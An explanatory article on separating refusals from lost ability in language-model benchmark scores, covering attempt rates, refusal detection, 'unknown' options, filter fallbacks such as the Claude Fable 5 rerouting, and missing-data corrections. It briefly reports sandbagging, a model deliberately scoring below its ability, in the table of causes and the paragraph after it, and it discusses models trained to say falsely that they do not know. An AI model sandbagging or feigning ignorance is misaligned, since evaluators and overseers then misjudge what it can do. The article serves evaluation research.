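# Telling refusal from lost ability in language model evaluations

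## Why a low score can mean two different things

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a language model's score is usually the share it answers correctly. The score falls by the same amount whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and declines to give it. Developers train chat models to decline many requests, especially on dangerous subjects, so researchers need further measurements to tell which of the two caused a low score.

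Two hypothetical models, A and B, take a test of 1,000 four-option questions. Model A declines 600 questions, answers 400 and gets 320 of those right. Model B answers all 1,000 and also gets 320 right. Both score 32%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so model B has little ability in the subject, while model A gets 80% of the questions it answers right. How model A would have done on the 600 questions it declined is unknown.

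### How a model comes to answer or decline

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to pick one. Refusals are generated the same way as answers. If the most likely first token is the "I" of "I can't help with that", the reply will probably be a refusal, even if the right answer also had a fair probability.

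Refusals differ from other replies as early as the first token. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) collected about 3,000 chats and recorded only the probabilities for the first token of each reply. From these, a simple classifier, which labels a chat by its three nearest neighbours, distinguished refusals from ordinary replies, greetings and thanks. Its accuracy was more than 99% on small open models and about 97% to 98% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose developers reveal probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens.

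Models learn to decline requests mostly in the later stages of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, none of which is labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human judgments of its replies. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) traces refusals to this later training and sorts them into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not. This later training can change when a model declines while leaving much of what it knows in place.

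Benchmark questions come in two main formats. A multiple-choice question lists options, and the model answers with a letter. For an open-ended question, the model writes its own answer, which a person or another model grades. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, for instance, a ChatGPT classifier marks each answer to a set of short factual questions as "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The format affects refusal as well as difficulty. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that two small models almost never refused hazardous questions in multiple-choice form, but refused some of the same questions when the options were removed.

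### Six causes of a missing right answer

An attempt is a response that commits to a substantive answer, right or wrong. A model can fail to give the right answer whether or not it makes an attempt, for at least six reasons.

| Cause | What happens | What follows about the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | The model declines because it judges the request unsafe or forbidden | Nothing |
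| Abstention | The model declines and reports that it does not know or cannot tell | The model lacks the answer, if the report is accurate |
| Outside filter | Separate software blocks the question or the reply | Nothing |
| Unparseable output | The model replies, but the scoring program finds no usable answer in the text | Nothing; the reply may contain the right answer |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately performs below its ability | The model knows more than it shows |
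| Incapacity | The model answers, tries to be right and fails | The model lacks the answer or cannot work it out |

A low score can mean that a model was unable to do a task or that it refused. Most readers assume inability, but the transcript often can't confirm this because models do not reliably give their reasons. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies. Of the replies that did not comply, 70% appealed to ethics or law, 6% to the model's own rules and 1% to some inability, while 23% gave no reason. (Ethical and rule-based refusals both count as policy refusals here.) First-token probabilities don't settle the question either. Kainan and Zychlinski noticed that when a request had a piece missing, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below, these probabilities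 were close to those for safety refusals, even though the models were unable to do the task.

A filter can be even harder to spot, because it may look like a broken connection. In the study by Li and colleagues, a safety filter blocked 2% of requests, and the evaluators saw only an error message. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) reports 95 errors in 37,500 queries. The researchers first blamed their own set-up, but errors continued after they rebuilt the software to retry each failed query up to five times. About 70% of the errors were on one topic, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and all of those came from two models by the French company Mistral. The researchers suspect deliberate avoidance but did not establish it. A scorer who discards such errors as random noise may be discarding refusals.

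A model can lose points for a correct answer if its output is unparseable. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores Japanese medical licensing questions with a fixed set of text rules. Some questions have two right options, and a model that writes both in one string with a comma between them gets no credit, because the program does not split the string. The transcript shows this formatting problem, but sandbagging produces an ordinary wrong answer, which a reader cannot tell from incapacity using a single transcript.

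### Two hard cases for the definitions

Suppose developers train a model not to discuss some event, and it replies "I don't know" when a user asks about it. The reply is worded like an abstention but has the same cause as a policy refusal. This happens in practice with some unlearning methods, which aim to remove particular knowledge from a model and train it to give stock replies. The templates in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) include "That hasn't been included in my training data." A model that learns this reply may give it whether or not it is true.

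Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found something similar in publicly released models. Open models from Chinese developers refuse, deflect or state falsehoods on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, but occasionally answer the same questions correctly. The researchers chose questions with low accuracy, so the rate of falsehoods cannot be generalized to other questions, but the occasional correct answers are good evidence that the models have some of the knowledge. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) also considers whether a model that declines on policy-sensitive subjects might lack the information, and concludes that this cannot be the whole explanation. Part of its case is that the model performs well on other subjects. That seems to me too weak on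 its own, since a model can be good at chemistry and still lack information about its maker's policies.

A grader who has only the transcript should record "I don't know" as an abstention. The label should change to policy refusal if there is independent evidence that the model was trained to give that answer. The change doesn't affect the attempt count, but it does affect what we can infer about the model's ability, because "I don't know" on a forbidden subject is poor evidence of ignorance.

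Vague answers are the other hard case. Asked how many people died in a political crackdown, a model may reply that accounts differ and the matter is complex. This isn't an explicit refusal, but a grader who knew the correct figure could not mark it right or wrong. A workable test is to count a reply as an attempt only if it commits to something that can be graded. Li and colleagues similarly classify a reply by whether it gives an answer, even if it claims otherwise, since models sometimes declare a refusal and then answer, or do the reverse. About 10% of the refusals in their data were implicit, so a search for phrases such as "I can't" would miss some of them.

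Researchers handle borderline replies differently. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a grading prompt that scores replies from 0 for a refusal or deflection to 100 for a direct answer, with 50 for a reply that hedges heavily. Counting attempts on that scale requires a cut-off, and the count depends on the cut-off. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) gives every reply one main label, either an attempt or one of three kinds of refusal, and separately flags replies that contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. The flag seems the better choice because it shows which replies were borderline.

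### The basic identity

Let N be the number of questions, A the number of attempts and C the number of correct answers. Then

C/N = (A/N) × (C/A)

or, in words, the overall score equals the attempt rate times the accuracy on attempted questions. The overall score counts declined questions as wrong, while the accuracy on attempted questions leaves them out. For model A the product is 0.40 × 0.80 and for model B it is 1.00 × 0.32, and both come to 0.32. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, write the same relation with c for the share of correct answers and r for the share of refusals, so that the accuracy on attempts is c/(1 − r). Their version assumes that every reply is either a refusal or an attempt. If a filter blocks 5% of the questions and the evaluator does not count those as refusals, 1 − r overstates the attempts and the accuracy comes out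 too low.

Real models can come close to the imaginary pair. OpenAI gives SimpleQA results for two of its own models:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions (calculated) | 46% | 24% |

The o4-mini model scores slightly higher overall, but its accuracy on the questions it answers is about half the other model's, and it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

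The identity is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the reasons for declining. A 40% attempt rate could come from policy refusals, abstentions, a filter or some mixture. Sandbagging instead lowers the other factor, accuracy on attempts, so it can be mistaken for ignorance.

### Capability and propensity

The two factors reflect an older distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it successfully. A model that knows an answer but declines to give it has the competence but does not show it in performance.

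Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. In the standard model of test-taking, the probability of success on a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the question, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they give each question a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and make the probability of success proportional to

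σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

which is high between the limits and falls away on both sides. One of the propensities they measure is the tendency to pronounce on things one does not know, as against prudent silence. With too little of it a model withholds answers it could have given, and with too much it makes things up.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that the propensity formula becomes the ordinary ability formula when the upper limit goes to infinity, meaning that too much of the tendency never does harm. A benchmark creates this situation when it gives zero for both wrong answers and declined questions. Guessing can then only help, so a model can score higher because it is more willing to answer, not because it knows more. The researchers warn that existing propensity tests have the opposite fault, because their results also reflect capability or refusal rules. In their experiments,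 ability and propensity measurements together predicted success better than either did alone. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), extends the work to more propensities and cites the EU's AI Code of Practice among the sources that recommend considering them.

### Which number a claim needs

A developer who says that dangerous knowledge is gone from a model is making a claim about capability. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has 3,668 four-option questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. If model A had scored its 32% there, it would have answered about 1,170 hazardous questions correctly, but a hasty reader would have seen a score close to random guessing and called the removal a success. Testing this claim requires the forced-answer accuracy, the share of all questions a model gets right when it has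 to answer every one. If the claim is instead that a chatbot will not give such information to its users, the attempt rate on open-ended requests is more relevant.

For someone choosing between products, the overall score is a fair place to start, because a declined question is no use to the customer whatever the model knows. Xun and colleagues defend this score for licensing exams because a model should not improve its apparent accuracy by skipping hard questions. Where wrong answers do damage, the buyer also needs the error rate. Pan and colleagues list a weighted score that subtracts a penalty for each attempt, c − p(1 − r), and use p = 0.2. On the SimpleQA figures, this gives 0.12 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.04 for o4-mini, which reverses their order. Refusal rates can also differ by language. In *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions overall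 but 2% of those in Zulu. Those rates are too low to move a ranking much, and the authors caution that such differences may reflect a provider's policies as well as the model's ability.

Diagnosing training damage requires the attempt rate and the accuracy on attempted questions, both before and after training. Suppose a model attempts every question and scores 64%, then scores 32% after a round of safety training. If it now attempts only 50% of the questions but is still right on 64% of those, the training has probably made it refuse too often. If it still attempts everything but is right half as often, the training has probably damaged its knowledge or its ability to use it. Studies of a model's internals face the same ambiguity. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts failure from a model's internal activity, with wrong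 answers and refusals under one label. Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a factual benchmark, so the classifier might have been detecting little more than upcoming refusals. With refusals excluded, its advantage over predictions from the prompt text alone fell from 24.94 to 20.76. About a sixth of the apparent signal had therefore come from refusals, while the rest did separate right answers from wrong ones.

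## Counting attempts and scoring refusals

To compute an attempt rate, someone has to decide for every reply whether the model committed to an answer. A person can do this for a few dozen transcripts, but for thousands, researchers search the replies for refusal phrases or have another model grade them. They may also ask each question several times and record how often the model declines, or add an "unknown" option and count how often the model picks it. Each method makes errors, most of which bias the attempt rate in a known direction.

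Suppose the true attempt rate is a. A detector wrongly flags a share f of the attempts as refusals, and it misses a share m of the real refusals. The measured attempt rate is then

a′ = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m

False flags matter most when refusals are rare. If a model declines 20 of 1,000 questions, a detector that finds 18 of those refusals but also flags 2% of the 980 attempts will report about 38 refusals, more than half of them false. Missed refusals also lower the measured accuracy on attempted questions, because each one counts as a wrong attempt.

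### Searching for refusal phrases

A phrase search counts a reply as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I can't help with that". Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, checked every hit from such a search over about 207,000 training examples. Only 57 of the 324 hits were refusals, so the raw count was nearly six times too high, and an attempt rate calculated from it would be too low. About half of the false hits hedged and then answered, and most of the others were quoted dialogue, role-play or phrases from the subject matter. Refusals were extremely rare in that data, though, and the same search would be much more accurate on a model that declines half its questions.

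A phrase search also misses implicit refusals like those in Li and colleagues' data, which makes the attempt rate too high.

Judging replies only by their openings can also miscount refusals. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, nearly all refusals by Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B open with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The researcher altered the model's internal activity so that it opened almost every reply this way. On 30 questions it had been getting wrong, only about 30% of the replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. On 30 questions it had been getting right, about half of the replies still contained the right answer. A search of the openings would have counted nearly all 60 replies as refusals.

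### Grading by another model

A judge model reads the whole reply, so it can recognise a refusal in unusual words or an answer that follows a hedge. In the same study, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies to 784 factual questions. Its instructions contained a decision rule and five worked examples, and for each question it was given the right answer, any acceptable alternatives and the reply. It was told to label each reply correct, refusal or wrong. If the program found no label in the judge's output, it recorded the reply as wrong, which counts every grading failure as an attempt and so raises the attempt rate.

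Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model with access to web search, then graded the same replies by the same rule. The two judges disagreed on 102 of them. The Gemini column below is calculated from the published counts of each kind of disagreement.

| | Judged by Qwen3-1.7B | Judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 235 | 196 |
| Wrong | 402 | 467 |
| Declined | 147 | 121 |
| Attempt rate | 81% | 85% |
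| Accuracy on attempted questions | 37% | 30% |

Gemini labelled 38 replies as wrong answers that Qwen had labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened with only 12. One reply that Qwen labelled a refusal shows how this can happen. Asked who was Treasury Secretary in January 2025, the model replied that there was no Secretary of the Treasury as of that month. This is a false claim, even though it sounds like a disclaimer about missing knowledge, so a grader that counts commitments should record a wrong attempt.

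The change in accuracy was larger and came mostly from 45 replies that Qwen accepted as correct and Gemini did not. A third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with Qwen on all 30 replies in a sample, but with so small a sample, the two could still disagree on up to one reply in ten overall.

### Asking each question several times

Models usually choose their next token partly at random, so a model may decline a question on one run and answer it on the next. Running each question several times gives a refusal frequency for that question instead of a yes-or-no label.

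Rath measured how much these labels change between runs on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Half of its questions ask about two people without giving any basis for choosing between them, so the right answer is "unknown". Rath put each question to several small models five times. For Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3.5-mini, which decline most of these questions, fewer than 1% of refusals changed to a stereotyped answer on another run. For OLMo-2-1B the share was 27%, not counting refusals that changed to the person who does not fit the stereotype.

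A single run still gives a fair estimate of the overall attempt rate, because chance refusals and chance answers average out over thousands of questions. But an unstable model would decline a different set of questions in another run, which affects any later measurement on the declined questions alone.

Running each question several times again requires a cut-off for counting it as declined. If a model declines a question on 20% of runs, the probability that it declines at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but the probability that it declines at least three times is only 6%. Someone who counts a question as declined after a single refusal will therefore report a much lower attempt rate than someone who goes by the majority. Using the mean frequency of refusal avoids the need for a cut-off. Making the model always choose its most likely token removes the randomness, but it also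 hides how close the model was to answering when it declined, or to declining when it answered.

### Offering an "unknown" option

When the answer choices include "unknown", the grader only has to read a letter, but it can still record the wrong one. Some scoring programs, when they find no clear answer, take the first A, B or C anywhere in the text, so they would score a reply beginning "As the passage does not say" as A. For the worst-affected models in Rath's study, this rule would have supplied up to 91% of the recorded answers, almost all of them A. The rule raises the attempt rate because it counts replies with no clear answer as attempts.

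A model can also choose this option when it would otherwise have answered. Rath added "Cannot be determined" to the science questions of the ARC-Challenge benchmark, all of which have an answer. The released version of SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, chose the new option 93% of the time, and its score fell by 23 points. On CommonsenseQA, where the added option was the sixth, all but one of the tested versions of the larger SmolLM2-1.7B chose it on fewer than 1% of questions. Rath attributes this to the model never having seen the sixth option's letter used as an answer.

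Rath mainly studies distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of a larger one. Developers often judge whether such a model is fair enough to release by its score on a test like BBQ. Distillation can make a model stop declining to answer when it should, and an obvious fix is to add examples of declining to the training data. Rath tried this on SmolLM2-1.7B by adding bias questions to a basic training set of 51,760 general instructions with answers. The added questions made up 1% to 7% of the total, and the answer to each was the letter of the "unknown" option. They came from BBQ categories that the later test left out.

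The test included the other half of BBQ, where the text gives enough information to answer and declining is a mistake. Rath calls the attempt rate on these questions the commitment rate. The BBQ columns below cover the 6,034 of these questions whose right answer goes against the stereotype. ARC-Easy is a set of easier science questions, which are also always answerable.

| Added training examples | BBQ: attempt rate | BBQ: correct | ARC-Easy: correct, no "unknown" option | ARC-Easy: correct, option offered | ARC-Easy: chose the option |
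|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 55.4% | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% "unknown" letters | 1.6% | 1.2% | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 7% "unknown" letters | 0.1% | 0.1% | 75% | 4% | 95% |
| 5% matched pairs, with a larger model's answers | 13.2% | 6.8% | 34% | 1% | 99% |

With only 1% of such examples, the model attempted 1.6% of the BBQ questions and got 1.2% of all of them right. About three quarters of its attempts were correct, against 63% for the model without the added examples, so the 1.2% score is not evidence that it had lost the ability to read a short passage. The higher accuracy on attempted questions doesn't show that the model improved, because it chose which questions to answer. On ARC-Easy, it scored 77% when it could not decline. If it would have answered the questions it didn't decline the same way in both conditions, it could have correctly answered about two thirds of those it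 declined.

The last row shows a real loss of ability. Rath paired each unanswerable question with an answerable twin, hoping to teach the model when to decline, and took the general answers from a larger model. The resulting model scored 34% on ARC-Easy even without an "unknown" option, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1% model also scored 34%, but only when it could decline, so one extra run without that option is enough to tell refusal from lost ability.

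Rath trained most of these versions only once, on a single small model, so the exact percentages could change. The habit appeared at every dose from 1% to 7%, but not when Rath presented the paired examples in a mixture of formats, including free text and shuffled options. The model trained on that mixture chose "Cannot be determined" on 4.9% of ARC-Challenge questions, compared with 7.1% for the model before any of this training.

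Scores that ignore attempts can even reward a model for declining to answer. Rath took the original model's recorded answers, changed 5% of the committed ones to "unknown", and recalculated a common bias score on 100 resamples of the questions. The score showed a false improvement in 99% of the resamples, compared with 12% when Rath calculated it on attempts only.

Free-form questions add a further check because they give the model no options to choose from. Rath asked two distilled versions of SmolLM2-1.7B the BBQ questions without options. A fixed rule counted a reply as an attempt if it named exactly one of the two people, as a refusal if it contained a refusal phrase, and as "other" otherwise. An audit found that the attempt label was right 98.5% of the time but did not measure how many attempts the rule missed, so the attempt rate could be too low. Neither version refused more than 5.5%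 of the questions. In multiple-choice form, a model trained with one of the same two recipes had chosen "unknown" on 59% of the ambiguous questions.

The two formats also disagreed on individual questions. Questions that lost a multiple-choice refusal were not clearly more likely to draw stereotyped free-form answers, as they should have been if the loss reflected a general readiness to stereotype. Their risk was 1.14 times that of other questions for one version and 0.97 times for the other, and both ranges of uncertainty include 1. An attempt rate from a test with an "unknown" option therefore describes how the model treats that option and is weak evidence about what it does in conversation.

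### Separating refusals from errors on PopQA

PopQA asks short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B refused 62.9% of these questions, while Qwen3-1.7B refused 1.7%.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 2,264 |
| Declined | 62.9% | 1.7% |
| Wrong (calculated) | 24.4% | 82.6% |
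| Correct (calculated) | 12.8% | 15.7% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions (calculated) | 34% | 16% |

Qwen scores slightly higher overall, but it answers more than four in five questions wrong, while Llama answers about one in four wrong. Grading by a plain text search for the right answer reverses their order, with Llama at 16.4% and Qwen at 15.6%. The difference in refusals is far too large for any grading rule to explain. Model size doesn't explain it either, because the larger Qwen3-4B refused only 1.6% of questions. The paper suggests that the difference comes from training, because Meta generated refusals for questions that Llama 3 answered confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen describe nothing similar.

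As on PopQA, the paper's classifier of internal activity lost part of its advantage on TriviaQA once Llama's refusals were left out. Llama refused 31.5% of the TriviaQA questions, and excluding them reduced the advantage from 21.25 to 17.71 percentage points. Qwen refused few questions, so excluding its refusals reduced the advantage only slightly, from 4.35 to 3.31 points on PopQA and from 9.57 to 9.36 on TriviaQA. Llama's internal activity still revealed more about correctness than Qwen's, but the gap was somewhat smaller.

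### Claude Fable 5 and the rerouted request

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) describes it and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one new model. Fable 5 was the public one, and separate classifiers screened the requests it received. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, lists the subjects screened for as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI model engineering.

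In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests in place of Fable 5. The answer did not mention the switch, so evaluators had to search a separate log for it. Programmers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal instead, unless they turned on the same fallback. Outside evaluators had no public access to Mythos 5, so they could not simply test the model without the filters.

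An evaluator who knows where to look can easily count refusals by the filter. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how this works in its evaluation software, Inspect. Only a refusal by the safety classifier triggers the fallback, and if the classifier blocks every model in the chain, the reply carries a machine-readable content-filter code. A refusal the model writes itself triggers nothing, so the evaluator still needs one of the other methods to find it.

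An evaluator can count blocked tasks as failures, fill in an older model's results or leave the tasks out. Suppose the filter blocks 8 of a test's 100 tasks, the new model solves 80 of the other 92, and the older model solves 5 of the 8. The three methods then give scores of 80%, 85% and about 87%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page by a company that tests models, covers the successor that Anthropic released in September. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback model. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

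| Blocked tasks | Worked example | Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 80/100 = 80% | 211/267 = 79.0% | How often does the filtered model solve a task without help? |
| Filled in by an older model | 85/100 = 85% | 227/267 = 85.0% | How often does a customer with the fallback get a solution? |
| Left out | 80/92 = 87% | 211/244 = 86.5% | How well does the model do on tasks that the filter lets through? |

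None of the three figures measures the underlying model's ability on the whole test. In the worked example, that ability must lie between 80%, if the model would have failed all 8 blocked tasks, and 88%, if it would have solved them all. The 87% is a good estimate only if the blocked tasks are about as hard as the others, which they may not be, because filters select tasks by subject.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, included the fallback model's answers in Fable 5's score. It tested Fable 5 before release and found that the fallback, Opus 4.8, took over in about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests. Most of those tasks were science questions. The published score of 64.9, then the highest of any model, therefore measures Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 combined.

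On one component, the very difficult question set Humanity's Last Exam, the pair scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of tasks as the fallback. If Artificial Analysis had counted those tasks as failures, the score would have been between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of them Opus 4.8 solved. Anthropic reported a lower fallback rate, under 5% of sessions, but ordinary sessions contain fewer hard science questions than these tests.

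Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for refusals and one with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5* attributes the fallback to the model's many refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares the two sets. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the overall Vals Index, which went from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

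These two GPQA scores also put bounds on the third, the model's accuracy on the questions that got through the filter. The difference between them, 37.6 points, is the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after a refusal, so the filter blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. It cannot have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly by itself. Fable 5's accuracy on the questions that got through was therefore between 89% and 100%. Its 94th place is a result of the filter and is almost no evidence of how much science the model knows.

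*Claude's Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made direct measurement of Fable 5's capabilities impossible. That conclusion is too strong for tests with few blocked tasks, where the range of possible scores is narrow, but about right for biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI saw nearly every question refused. The article also notes that Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so a score measured with them on may soon be out of date.

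Long tasks are harder to sort into attempts and refusals, because a model can start work and then refuse. Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended computer work, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took part, and 22.0% overall. Those rates are consistent only if Opus 4.8 took part in about 15% of tasks, so the 35% probably counts something else. LatchBio, a biology software company, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had already run four commands. These tasks are not attempts, because the model never commits to a result, but a grader who looks only for signs of work would count them as attempts.

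The unit of counting also matters. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens across its index. Comparing this with the 8% of tasks in June doesn't show that the filter became looser, because a blocked task may need many tokens or very few. The company also reported a 93.4% attempt rate for Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It ran the model with the fallback on, so a question that Fable 5.1 never received may be counted as an attempt.

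## Accuracy on attempted questions and its selection problem

Accuracy on attempted questions is not the score the model would have had if it had answered everything. The model's own behaviour determines which questions count, and they may be easier or harder for it than the rest. Let a be the attempt rate, α the accuracy on attempted questions and δ the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it declined. Its accuracy on the whole test would be

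F = aα + (1 − a)δ

so using α as an estimate of F gives an error of

α − F = (1 − a)(α − δ)

In words, the error is the share of declined questions times the gap in accuracy between attempted and declined questions. The hypothetical Model A answered 400 of 1,000 questions and got 80% of those right. If it could only have guessed among four options on the other 600, its accuracy on the whole test would be 47%, so the 80% is 33 points too high. If it knew the declined questions well and would have got 90% of them right, its accuracy on the whole test would be 86%, so the 80% is 6 points too low.

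The error can't exceed the share of declined questions, so on many tests it hardly matters. In *HealMed*, o4-mini refused only one of 3,600 open-ended medical questions (0.03%).

When models decline often, two with the same ability can score quite differently. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) compares two image classifiers that made identical predictions. One answered only when it was at least 80% confident, the other only when it was at least 50% confident. The classifier with the 80% threshold had an answer rate 20 percentage points lower and scored 0.06 higher, out of 1, on the images it answered.

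Pan and colleagues produced the same effect in language models by changing only the prompt, which left the models' knowledge unchanged. They gave five models four sets of instructions that encouraged refusal to different degrees. From the runs with the fewest refusals to those with the most, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions rose by 49% of its average level, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell by 80% of its average level.

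### Three kinds of missing answer

Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) sets out three standard cases for exams, which carry over to language models as follows.

| Why the model declines | Statistical name | Example | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reasons unrelated to correctness | Missing completely at random | A faulty connection loses one reply in ten | A fair estimate of whole-test accuracy |
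| For reasons related to correctness only through features the evaluator can see, such as topic | Missing at random | A model refuses most chemistry questions, whether or not it knows the answers | Biased, but the evaluator can correct it topic by topic |
| For reasons related to correctness itself, even within a topic | Not missing at random | A model replies "I don't know" to questions it would get wrong | Biased, and the attempts alone do not show by how much |

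Policy refusal is closest to the middle case, because the wording or subject of a request usually triggers it. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a paper on tests for social bias, reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused prompts about some groups more often than others. The tests removed refusals before scoring, so they covered those groups less well. The evaluator can see which group each prompt names, but the cause of the refusals is less clear. For example, the model may refuse prompts about North Koreans because of sanctions rather than bias about nationality.

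Suppose a test has 500 history and 500 chemistry questions. A model answers all the history questions and gets 60% right, but it refuses 400 of the chemistry questions and gets 90% of the other 100 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions is 390/600, or 65%. The correction gives the two subjects equal weight, as the test does, which raises the estimate to 75%. That estimate is too high if the 100 chemistry questions the model answered were easier than the 400 it refused. If it had refused all 500, there would be no answers from which to estimate its accuracy in chemistry.

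Abstention belongs in the last row of the table if the model is at all more likely to decline questions it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues measure this tendency with a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between the probability that a model declines a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong. An index of 0 means declining is unrelated to error, and 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

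An index of that size causes a large bias. Pan and colleagues model the tendency to decline and the tendency to be wrong as two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ. For a model that declines half the questions and could answer half of them correctly, the share of all questions that it both attempts and gets right is then

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π

An index of 0.48 corresponds to ρ = 0.5, which makes this share one third. The model would get 67% of its attempted questions right and would have got 33% of the declined ones, although its accuracy on the whole test would be 50%. Pan and colleagues caution that their index may not apply to safety refusals, where there is less reason to expect a model to decline the questions it doesn't know the answers to.

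Choe and colleagues take a more hopeful view of missing answers. A classifier cannot see the answer key, so for any one fixed question, its decision to decline cannot depend on whether the key agrees with its prediction. If it declines at random, with some chance of answering every question, an evaluator can estimate its whole-test score as the average over all questions of

m(x) + (t/e(x)) × (s − m(x))

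Here m(x) is the score predicted for question x from similar questions that the classifier answered, e(x) is the estimated probability that the classifier attempts x, t is 1 for an attempt and 0 otherwise, and s is the actual score on an attempt. The second term corrects the prediction and gives the most weight to answered questions of a kind the classifier usually declines.

In a simulation, two classifiers had whole-test accuracies of 86% and 74%, but on attempted questions they scored 86% and 81%, which shrank the difference from 12 points to 5. When the researchers estimated m(x) and e(x) with flexible methods such as random forests, the formula's 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference in about the expected 5% of runs. With linear methods, which could not fit the pattern of abstentions, the intervals missed it in nearly every run. Intervals based on m(x) alone missed it in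 at least 64% of runs with every method.

The method is harder to apply to language models. A model that always refuses a request has e(x) = 0, and Choe and colleagues point out that its hidden answers could be arbitrarily bad. Their proof also assumes that the hidden prediction for a given input is the same every time. A language model that reasons before it answers may find the solution on one run and decline on another because it did not find it. The answers it gives would then be more accurate than those it would have given on the runs it declined, even for the same question.

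### Two SimpleQA scores from 2024

An evaluator can calculate worst-case bounds without assuming anything about why the model declined, as in the earlier example with eight blocked tasks. Whole-test accuracy must lie between the overall score and that score plus the share of questions declined. These bounds require only that the grading is correct and that the model would give the same answers to the questions it did attempt if it also attempted the rest.

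*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports SimpleQA results for eight models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. The results for two of them show how much the models' ranking can depend on declined questions.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38.2% | 28.9% |
| Wrong | 60.8% | 36.1% |
| Declined | 1.0% | 35.0% |
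| Accuracy on attempted questions (calculated) | 38.6% | 44.5% |
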